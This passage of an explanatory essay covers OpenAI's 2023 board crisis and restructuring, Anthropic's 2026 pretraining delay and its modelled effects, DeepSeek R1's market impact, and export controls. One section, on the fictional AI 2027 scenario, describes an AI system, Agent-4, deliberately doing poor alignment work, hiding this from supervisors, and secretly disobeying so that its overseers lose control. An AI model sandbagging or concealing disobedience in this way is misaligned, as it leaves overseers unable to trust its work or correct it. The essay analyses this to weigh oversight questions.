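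That deal was part of a wider restructuring. Since 2019 OpenAI's business had been a subsidiary that limited investors' profits. It now became a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held shares worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). If Microsoft's 27% was worth $135 billion, the whole business was worth $500 billion and the foundation owned about 26% of it.

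OpenAI restructured mainly because it needed money, though the board crisis may have hastened the change. Its founders had discussed a for-profit company in 2017, when they realised how much computing power they would need, and by 2025 the sums were far larger. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* explains that the limit on profits made investors nervous. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) adds that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on removing the old structure. Altman said in court that he could not have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that Altman's firing and return "kicked off" the restructuring effort. The order of events fits, and the crisis gave investors another reason to demand a change,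 but OpenAI would have needed the money in any case.

The crisis may have had more influence on the kind of restructuring OpenAI attempted. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Toner and McCauley would probably have fought such a plan, but they had left the board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained concessions instead. The foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a product release. Under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), the directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

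The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the business. The directors did try in November 2023, and their failure is probably the best evidence for Weissman's view. Altman was chief executive of both the foundation and the company, and he eventually answered "I have no present intent of doing so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he would be able to fire himself.

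### Whether it was a turning point

The case that the crisis was a turning point rests on the board's power to remove the chief executive. Four directors used this power lawfully and unanimously, but reversed the decision within five days. They had no way to make researchers stay after dismissing Altman, and Microsoft had the money, computers and licence to let those researchers continue their work there. Any later board knows this and will hesitate to dismiss a chief executive. The directors most willing to do so also lost their seats as a result of the firing.

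Two objections weaken this argument without refuting it. First, Microsoft's licence and the employees' valuable shares predate the crisis, so the board's power may already have been mostly nominal before the firing. The crisis would then have exposed an existing weakness that nobody had tested. Second, the directors handled the firing badly: they gave no convincing public explanation, did not prepare Microsoft and relied on an interim chief executive who did not support them. A better-prepared board might have succeeded, which would make the crisis weaker evidence of what a nonprofit board can do.

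The opposing case starts from how little changed at OpenAI. On 29 November, Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that the company had not lost a single employee or customer and that its research plan was clear. Murati returned to her role as chief technology officer, and the researchers who had resigned came back. Commercial pressure long predated the crisis. In her complaints of September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Murati wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that, for Altman, "it didn't matter how we got to this number". The company's value rose from $86 billion in the planned share sale to $852 billion by the time of the trial, but Altman had pursued growth both before and after the crisis.

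The board's membership and people's views of what a board could do both changed with the crisis. OpenAI's turn towards commerce fails the timing test, because it began no later than 2019 and was already moving quickly in 2022, before the crisis of November 2023.

The change of board clearly depended on the firing. Toner might have lost her seat anyway, since Sutskever recalled discussing her removal with Altman after she published an article that praised Anthropic. But it is hard to see why McCauley and Sutskever would have left the board at the same time. The restructuring and the new terms with Microsoft depended mainly on OpenAI's need for money and computing power. Sutskever's departure from OpenAI and his new company depended partly on the firing.

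The shift in power has persisted. Altman still runs OpenAI, and no later board has tried to remove him. But Microsoft's observer seat, which looked like an important gain in November 2023, lasted less than eight months.

The effects most clearly due to the crisis came quickly. The new directors took over within two weeks, and Altman was back on the board by March 2024. The later changes came over almost two years and also had other causes, which grew stronger as OpenAI raised more money. The crisis was therefore a turning point in who could restrain OpenAI's chief executive from inside the company. There is much less evidence that it changed what OpenAI built or how fast, since Altman was already setting that course when the board fired him.

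## Whether a few people could have redirected AI in November 2023

OpenAI's board could not make its decision last a week. In *AI 2027*, a small group has much more power, and one committee's choice determines whether humanity survives. A few people can redirect AI only if their decision holds and changes what gets built, how soon, or who controls it.

### The committee in AI 2027

In the story, the US government expands its contract with OpenBrain in October 2027 to set up an Oversight Committee that includes government officials and the company's leaders. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after employees protest, much as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

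The committee jointly manages the company, so it decides what happens to Agent-4. By then, about 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running, each at about 50 times human thinking speed. If the committee chooses to slow down, OpenBrain locks the copies' shared memory, so they have to communicate in English, which researchers can read, instead of neuralese. If the committee chooses to continue, OpenBrain gives Agent-4 brief extra training, the warning signs stop, and the research goes on.

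Neither choice removes OpenBrain's competitors. In the slowdown ending, the president removes them by using the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the leading American rivals' computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The committee's decision therefore holds partly because the state backs it.

### What the board had and what it lacked

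A small group needs five things for such a decision to stick:

- Legal authority: the law or a contract lets the group decide.
- Obedience: the people or systems that do the work carry out the decision.
- Computing power and money: the group controls them, or at least their supplier won't offer them to people who defy it.
- Private information: the group knows enough to judge for itself, and nobody else has the models and methods needed to continue without it.
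- No rival able to carry on: stopping one project stops the work, or slows it substantially.

OpenAI's board had legal authority. Nobody overturned the firing in court, and even Altman's return required the directors' agreement.

The board could not get the staff to obey it. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, and to continue OpenAI's research without Altman, the board would have needed most of them to stay.

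Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money. It could have withheld both from Altman's group, which would have made leaving OpenAI far less attractive to employees. Instead, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised them jobs at matching pay.

The board also had little private information. Toner later said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data to continue even if OpenAI disappeared.

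Finally, OpenAI had capable rivals. Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. The strongest versions of both were roughly as good as GPT-4. If the staff had been perfectly loyal, the board could have stopped OpenAI's research, but others would have caught up within a few months.

The directors were dismissing an executive they didn't trust, not voting on whether to slow AI down. The crisis therefore tests whether a small group could enforce a much more modest decision than the one in *AI 2027*.

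### If the board had refused to take Altman back

Emmett Shear, the board's second interim chief executive, would then have stayed in charge. Two months earlier he had written on social media that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. Judged by his stated views, this is the closest that November 2023 came to a slowdown ending. But when he took the job, Shear said he would not have accepted it without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI would also have had few employees left whose work he could slow.

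Most of the employees would probably have gone to Microsoft. Some would have joined Google or Anthropic or started companies instead, since signing the letter was easier than actually moving to Microsoft. Moving hundreds of people, setting up their systems again and settling disputes over who owned what might have delayed their work by one to six months.

A delay of that length would have let Google and Anthropic take the lead in early 2024, but the best available models would have been about as capable as they were in reality. The delay might have affected reasoning models more, since OpenAI was ahead there with o1 in September 2024. Those models might have arrived a few months later, but the same researchers would still have been pursuing the same ideas on the same company's computers.

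The technology would have changed little beyond the name of the company developing it, but ownership would have changed more. OpenAI's nonprofit would have kept the rights to ChatGPT but had almost nobody to develop it, and the researchers would have worked for an ordinary listed company. There would have been no foundation with a large stake in their work, and no charity through which attorneys general could later demand safety conditions. Those are real losses, and they affect who profits from AI and who supervises it.

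### If OpenAI had merged with Anthropic

The merger looks like a bigger change, because it might have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies' research. It also had some basis in OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

But a merger would not have solved the board's problems with its employees and Microsoft. Employees who threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal had no obvious reason to stay and work for a competitor. Microsoft would still have had its licence and its offer to hire them. Amazon and Google, two of Microsoft's main rivals, had also just invested in Anthropic, and all three companies would have wanted to influence the terms. Most likely, Anthropic would have grown and owned OpenAI's brand, most of OpenAI's researchers would have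 moved to a Microsoft laboratory, and the number of leading developers would have stayed the same.

If most of the researchers had stayed, the merger could have changed the course of AI. One company would have had the two strongest groups outside Google, and its longer lead would have made it easier to slow down. It is uncertain whether Amodei would have done so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them. This works best for a company in the lead, so a merged company would probably have kept building stronger models while doing more safety work.

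### Why the fictional committee might hold more power

A defender of the plot can reply that OpenAI's directors lost because the company relied on people who could resign, while OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, which can't. Agent-4's 300,000 copies do as much thinking each day as 15 million people, so a walkout by OpenBrain's few hundred researchers would barely slow the work. The committee also has the government's support, and OpenBrain is well ahead of its American competitors. On this view, the crisis at OpenAI came too early to test the plot, and small groups will gain power as AI takes over more of the research.

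The reply is a good one, but AI systems can also disobey, and they may do so secretly. Agent-4 cannot resign, but it deliberately does poor work on alignment and hides this from its supervisors. OpenAI's directors knew within three days that their staff would not follow them, because the staff said so in a signed letter. A committee that depends on AI systems might see every sign that they had obeyed an order and never learn that they had ignored it. In *AI 2027*, the committee that chooses to continue loses control in this way.

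OpenBrain's lead over other American companies is also larger than any lead visible in 2026. Amodei writes that the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Because they are so close, the presence of rivals is the hardest of the five conditions to get around, as a recent decision at Anthropic illustrates.

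### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

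Unlike the firing of Altman, this decision met no visible resistance. Investors did not pull out either. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, although they had been volatile since the company's stock market debut. Anthropic's leaders seem to have had authority, obedient staff, money and the relevant information, but they had no power over their rivals.

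Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project disagreed the next day. Its model's median estimate of the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate comes from a simulation of AI speeding up AI research. In the simulation, better AI finds better training methods, which combine with more computing power to produce better AI. The forecasters compare when AI reaches a given ability with and without the delay. Because many inputs are uncertain, they report the median of a wide range of results.

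The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Its staff and existing models can spend the six weeks finding better methods to use in the run that starts in January. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this an overhang, meaning discoveries that a company has made but not yet used. They were analysing a proposed industry-wide limit on pretraining, but the same reasoning applies to one company's delay. When the company resumes, it can catch up very quickly. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later stages of training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, the most important work can continue while a pretraining run is delayed.

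Simple arithmetic shows what the estimate implies. Suppose that the only lasting loss is the extra help that the new model would have given researchers during the weeks when it is late. If $d$ is the length of the delay, $v_0$ the speed of research with the old model and $v_1$ the speed with the new one, the time lost is

$$L = d\left(1 - \frac{v_0}{v_1}\right)$$

With $d$ at 42 days, a loss of 2 to 3 days means that research with the old model runs at 93% to 95% of its speed with the new one. If the new model doubled research speed, the loss would be 21 days. The AI Futures Project's simulation is much more detailed than this formula, but its result also depends on how much of the research has to wait for the new model.

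Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. Working independently of Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to study such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

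| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
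| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A two-week wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model, so the lost time accumulates. But the 60-day wait adds only about four months of delay. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

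### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the delay's direct effect on capabilities, not what Anthropic does with the time. If better security stops someone from stealing the model, or better training makes it more trustworthy, the six weeks may be worth much more than those 2 to 3 days.

It also leaves out imitation, which is central to Amodei's strategy. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Rivals do sometimes respond to each other. After OpenAI's chief scientist published data on OpenAI's pretraining progress, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But a company gives up far less by publishing a graph than by losing six weeks. OpenAI did pause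 training for two weeks earlier in 2026, but *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this followed a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so the pause was a response to an incident rather than to a competitor's example.

Other companies would also have to do more than copy this delay for imitation to matter much. If every leading company postponed one pretraining run by six weeks but kept its researchers at work, the same reasoning would still give a delay of days. The effect would be larger if Anthropic's example made it easier to agree on longer waits or to stop research as well. Irving (2026) defends a stronger unilateral pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, in which one company stops work on capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company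 can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than first negotiating a common definition.

Rivals could also respond by speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pulls competitors towards better safety only by staying near the front, and that staying there encourages them to race towards superintelligence too. A full estimate would have to weigh that pressure against any good example Anthropic sets, and establish how much of the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

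The model's other assumptions also affect its results. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a related model in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising result will hold up in real use. That change moves the date at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. Differences between two runs of one model can be more reliable than the dates themselves, but an estimate of 2 or 3 days still depends on how accurately the model describes research.

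Anthropic's delay nevertheless reveals a weakness in the single-event plot. The company's leaders enforced their decision, but on the best available estimate it barely changed when dangerous AI will arrive. The OpenAI crisis could not show this because the board failed to enforce its decision.

A government has power over several companies at once, which is why officials sit on the committee in *AI 2027*. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. But a company can still use a model for research after it is taken off the market, and American officials have no authority over Chinese developers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has a large enough advantage to slow down, with about nine times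 as much AI computing power as China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

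## DeepSeek R1, the market fall and the industry afterwards

In January 2025 many investors feared that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built a leading model with very little computing power, which would make an American lead in computing power matter less. DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as o1, the best reasoning model that OpenAI then sold to programmers, at about one twenty-seventh of the price.

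### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose model that it had released in December 2024, also with open weights. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs much less computation than most models of its size. To turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a loop of four steps:

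1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks.
2. A program rewards answers that are correct and in the right format.
3. For each question, the program compares every answer's reward with the average of the 16.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, then moves on to new questions.

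The size and direction of the adjustment for answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, depend on its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.58 and each correct one has an advantage of +1.73, which would be higher if fewer answers were correct.

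DeepSeek ran this loop 10,400 times to make a first version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples, but its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew much longer. The reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to V3 and made R1 with several thousand readable examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning.

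DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 was "on par with OpenAI-o1", which was roughly right. Epoch AI found that o1 was ahead on 6 of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave both models' scores. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish benchmarks on which their own models do well.

### What the prices and costs covered

DeepSeek charged programmers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, according to S&P Global. The price gap was much larger than the efficiency gap. Epoch AI attributes most of the price gap to OpenAI's large profit margins, since DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to what it cost to run.

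The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training the base model, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives the cost of the reinforcement learning. Both count hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with US export rules, and assume each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: later stages | 124,000 | $248,000 |
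| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

V3 cost $5.576 million to train, and turning it into R1 cost another $294,000. The popular claim that R1 cost about $6 million is right only if it includes V3, and only for the final training runs. The V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from its figure. Neither figure includes salaries or the price of chips. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, notes that the 10,000 older Nvidia chips DeepSeek had reportedly bought would alone have cost close to $80 million.

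Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Epoch AI checked the V3 figure by multiplying the parameters in use by the number of training tokens, and found that the stated hours were, if anything, high for a model of that design. This suggests the stated cost was accurate, though it covered only part of DeepSeek's spending. It was still far below comparable estimates for American models, such as $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

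DeepSeek published the $5.576 million figure in December 2024, on the fifth page of the V3 report. The same report named R1, because DeepSeek had used a version of it to produce training examples for V3. Nvidia's shares nevertheless closed at a record on 6 January. If investors react to news as quickly as event studies assume, the cost claim should have moved prices before the new year. In late January, investors also learned that the cheap base model could support a reasoning model as good as o1, and far more people were paying attention. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to 27 January, a week after R1's release. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store.

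### The fall of 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% that Monday, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5%. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, more than twice the previous record one-day loss for any company, which was also Nvidia's (Reuters, 2025).

The event-study formula gives the part of Nvidia's fall that the wider market does not explain. Nvidia's shares usually move more than the market, so a beta of 2 is a reasonable assumption. With alpha at zero and a market return of −1.5%, Nvidia's predicted return is 2 × −1.5% = −3.0%, and its abnormal return is −17.0% − (−3.0%) = −14.0%.

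This calculation has a flaw, because Nvidia is itself part of the S&P 500. *Nvidia Almost Single-Handedly Takes Down the S&P 500* (2025) calculates that Nvidia, with 6.8% of the index, accounted for four-fifths of its fall. The other companies together fell by only about 0.4%. Using their return as the market's return makes the abnormal return larger:

| Assumed beta | Abnormal return, whole index | Abnormal return, index without Nvidia |
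|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −15.5% | −16.6% |
| 1.5 | −14.8% | −16.4% |
| 2.0 | −14.0% | −16.2% |
| 2.5 | −13.3% | −16.0% |

The choice of beta hardly matters here because it changes the result by at most about two percentage points. If Nvidia's abnormal returns usually varied by 2.5% a day, even the smallest figure in the table would be more than five times that. However, the size of an abnormal return doesn't show what caused it.

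The pattern of losses is better evidence that investors were worried about demand for AI computing. According to an Associated Press report carried by Milwaukee Independent, the largest fall in the S&P 500 was 28.3%, at Vistra, a power company whose shares had soared on the expected electricity needs of data centres. Constellation Energy, which planned to restart a nuclear plant to supply Microsoft, fell by 20.8%. Meanwhile, 351 companies in the index rose, more than would have risen in a general panic.

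Companies that use AI may have gained. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), an early draft, measures abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January. Makers of AI models and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average. Among other firms, those that had often discussed generative AI on earnings calls did 1.2 percentage points better than those that had not. The window starts on the first trading day after R1's release, so the results don't depend on picking the worst day. But it also includes the 21 January announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which lifted several AI shares before they fell.

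### A second Chinese release with different losers

On 16 July 2026, eighteen months after R1's release, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. The economist Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy compares the two episodes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026).

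Both models were close to the best available, but K3 was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to complete the same tests. Running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 was less than half as fast. xAI's Grok 4.5, which was slightly less capable, cost only $640 to test.

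Share prices nevertheless fell after both releases. Taboga compares closing prices at the start and end of each window:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
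| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |

The main indices fell by almost the same amount after K3 as after R1, but different companies lost most. Taboga reads the fall after R1 as a response to news about the cost of producing AI. If leading models needed far less computing, analysts had overestimated future chip sales. K3 instead showed that one more company could supply a leading model at roughly the existing price, which was worst for companies selling similar models. Until then, Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model. Tencent and Xiaomi, which also develop models but have other large businesses, did not suffer comparable losses.

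Taboga warns that the figures are "not estimates of causal effects". Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July 2026, semiconductor shares were also falling generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such events could have enlarged or reduced the falls, so the effect of each release could be smaller or larger than the figures.

The near-identical index figures are probably a coincidence. The R1 window covers one trading day and the K3 window covers two, and a 1.5% fall is less unusual over two days than over one. The two falls also had different sources. Nvidia accounted for about four-fifths of the first but, assuming the same index weight, only about a fifth of the second.

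Comparing the companies whose shares fell is more informative, but Zhipu and MiniMax were not listed in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether investors would have sold their shares after R1 too. The difference in Nvidia's losses doesn't have this problem, and it supports Taboga's reading.

Taboga also argues that open-weight models move profits around the AI industry without eliminating them. Most customers buy a service that includes the software around the model, links to search and other tools, computers to run it all, and contractual guarantees, none of which a company gives away by publishing weights. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it lacked the computers to serve them. Taboga compares this to open-source software, where free web-server programs helped build the commercial internet and so created demand for paid databases and cloud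 computing. Taboga acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because volunteers wrote much of the early open-source software, whereas companies pay for expensive training runs and publish the weights for strategic reasons.

### Chips, data centres and prices since then

Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, according to Mok, and the Nasdaq 100 recovered its losses within days, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted*. Nvidia's shares stayed depressed until the summer, partly because President Trump's tariffs pushed the whole market down in April. Insurance Journal (2026) reported a year after the fall that the shares had since risen 58%. That figure starts from the price after the 17% loss, so the shares were about 31% above their price before the fall.

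Spending on data centres kept growing too. Three days before the fall, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would invest up to $65 billion in 2025, and it spent about $72 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $230 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. Their plans for 2026, as Fortune reported them in October, add up to as much as $740 billion. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

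Investors had assumed that more efficient AI would need fewer chips. If each task needs a tenth of the computing, however, total demand rises if people do more than ten times as many tasks in response. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century study of coal. Taboga sees Nvidia's revenue growth as an example. The growth refutes the prediction of falling demand, but it doesn't show that efficiency was the cause. Companies were also training larger models and selling agents that use many more tokens per task, and they would have done both without R1.

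R1's effect on prices is less clear. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes how OpenAI cut prices and released a cheaper reasoning model, o3-mini, within days of R1 becoming famous. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and planned to release it around the end of January, so R1 may have influenced its price but not the decision to release it.

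The most capable models are still expensive. In July 2026 OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, compared with $60 for o1 in January 2025. DeepSeek's best model now costs more than R1 did. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) lists V4 Pro's late-2026 prices as $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output, and those of the smaller V4.1 Flash as $0.30 and $1.20, with half-price use outside peak hours. Buyers get much better models for their money than they did in January 2025, but R1 did not force the leading companies to match its price.

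### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

The number of open-weight models from China grew quickly after R1. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) uses records from the company's own model-sharing site to show that Baidu went from no releases there in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- or ninefold. Among models less than a year old, Chinese ones had more downloads than those of any other country. Some Western companies also built on Chinese models. For example, the American startup Deep Cogito made its leading open-weight model by training DeepSeek's V3 further.

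Downloads show interest in a model but not how much people use it. Taboga estimates use from data on OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models. The last column below covers everything except the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It consists largely of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, but also includes American open-weight models and smaller companies' closed models.

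| Week beginning | All use, trillions of tokens | Closed models of the four US companies | Their share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four companies' share barely changed in the year after R1. It then fell sharply over the following six months, when developers could choose among much newer models. Even in those six months, use of the four companies' closed models almost tripled. OpenRouter's data probably exaggerate the shift, because its customers can switch models easily and many are developers who watch costs closely. Large companies that have built their systems around one supplier switch more slowly, though some do. The American startup Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

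### Turning point or hiccup

Hugging Face calls R1 a turning point because it lowered three barriers. Developers could download a strong reasoning model and study how DeepSeek had made it. The MIT licence let companies adapt and sell the model. Chinese companies also gained confidence that they could compete through open releases. Hugging Face has an interest in the success of open models, but its records of who released which models are hard to dismiss.

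*DeepSought* (Siegler, 2026) calls the episode "more of a hiccup". Nvidia recovered, American companies kept spending, and by January 2026 DeepSeek's app was no longer among the 500 most popular in Apple's American store. But Siegler agrees that DeepSeek helped China take the lead in open models. Siegler's verdict differs from Hugging Face's mainly because Siegler is judging the predicted upheaval in the American industry, while Hugging Face is judging the supply of open models.

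Some claims overstate R1's effect. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that R1 invalidated, within a single news cycle, the assumption that leading AI needs massive computing infrastructure. But the companies with the most to lose if that assumption were wrong have since more than tripled their annual spending. Sherwood News credits R1 with pushing the whole industry towards reasoning models, though OpenAI had already previewed o1 in September 2024 and Google had released its own reasoning model that December.

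The timing only partly supports Hugging Face, because Alibaba had been publishing the weights of its Qwen models since 2023 and V3 was already open before R1. The change is clearer at companies that had kept their best models closed. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued for closed models, but less than four weeks after R1's release Baidu announced that it would open its next Ernie model. At the end of January, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August OpenAI released two.

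Much of this would probably have happened without R1, only later. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients gradually during 2024. Moonshot published a similar reinforcement-learning method on the same day as R1, so it can't have copied DeepSeek's paper, although it didn't release that model's weights. Alibaba released an open-weight preview of a reasoning model in November 2024 and the much stronger Qwen3 in April 2025. Qwen3 may have benefited from R1's published method, but Alibaba was clearly already developing open-weight reasoning models. Without R1, developers would probably have waited three to six months longer for an open-weight model as good as o1. It is harder to say when Baidu or OpenAI would have changed course, because both were responding to competition that R1 had made much more obvious.

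Most of the share-price fall happened in one trading day, and the expected drop in demand for chips never came. Open-weight models, by contrast, have been spreading for almost two years through releases by a dozen companies, and they overtook the leading closed models on OpenRouter only in 2026.

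## DeepSeek R1, export controls and talk of a race with China

When DeepSeek released R1, the United States had been restricting sales of AI chips to China for more than two years. Many people in Washington took R1 as showing whether that policy had worked. The table shows the main changes before and after R1's release.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
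| October 2023 | Ban extended to the H800 and A800 chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule and rule on chip factories | Tighter |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Donald Trump takes office | |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 chip | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government stops enforcing the diffusion rule | Looser |
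| July 2025 | Government promises licences for the H20 | Looser |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Subsidiaries rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Sales of the stronger H200 chip allowed case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

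### Four rounds of tightening before R1

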